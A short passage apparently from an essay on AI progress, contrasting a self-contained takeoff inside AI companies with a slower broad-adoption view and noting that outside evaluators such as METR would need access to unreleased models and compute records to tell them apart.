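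In a self-contained takeoff, the gap between internal and released models should widen while the Census and McKinsey figures change slowly. If the broad view is right, progress inside the companies should slow until they get new kinds of data from customers or much larger supplies of chips, then pick up again. To tell these patterns apart, outside evaluators would need access to unreleased models and to the companies' records of computing power. METR had some of that access at Anthropic for eleven weeks, but its report doesn't cover OpenAI or Google DeepMind.
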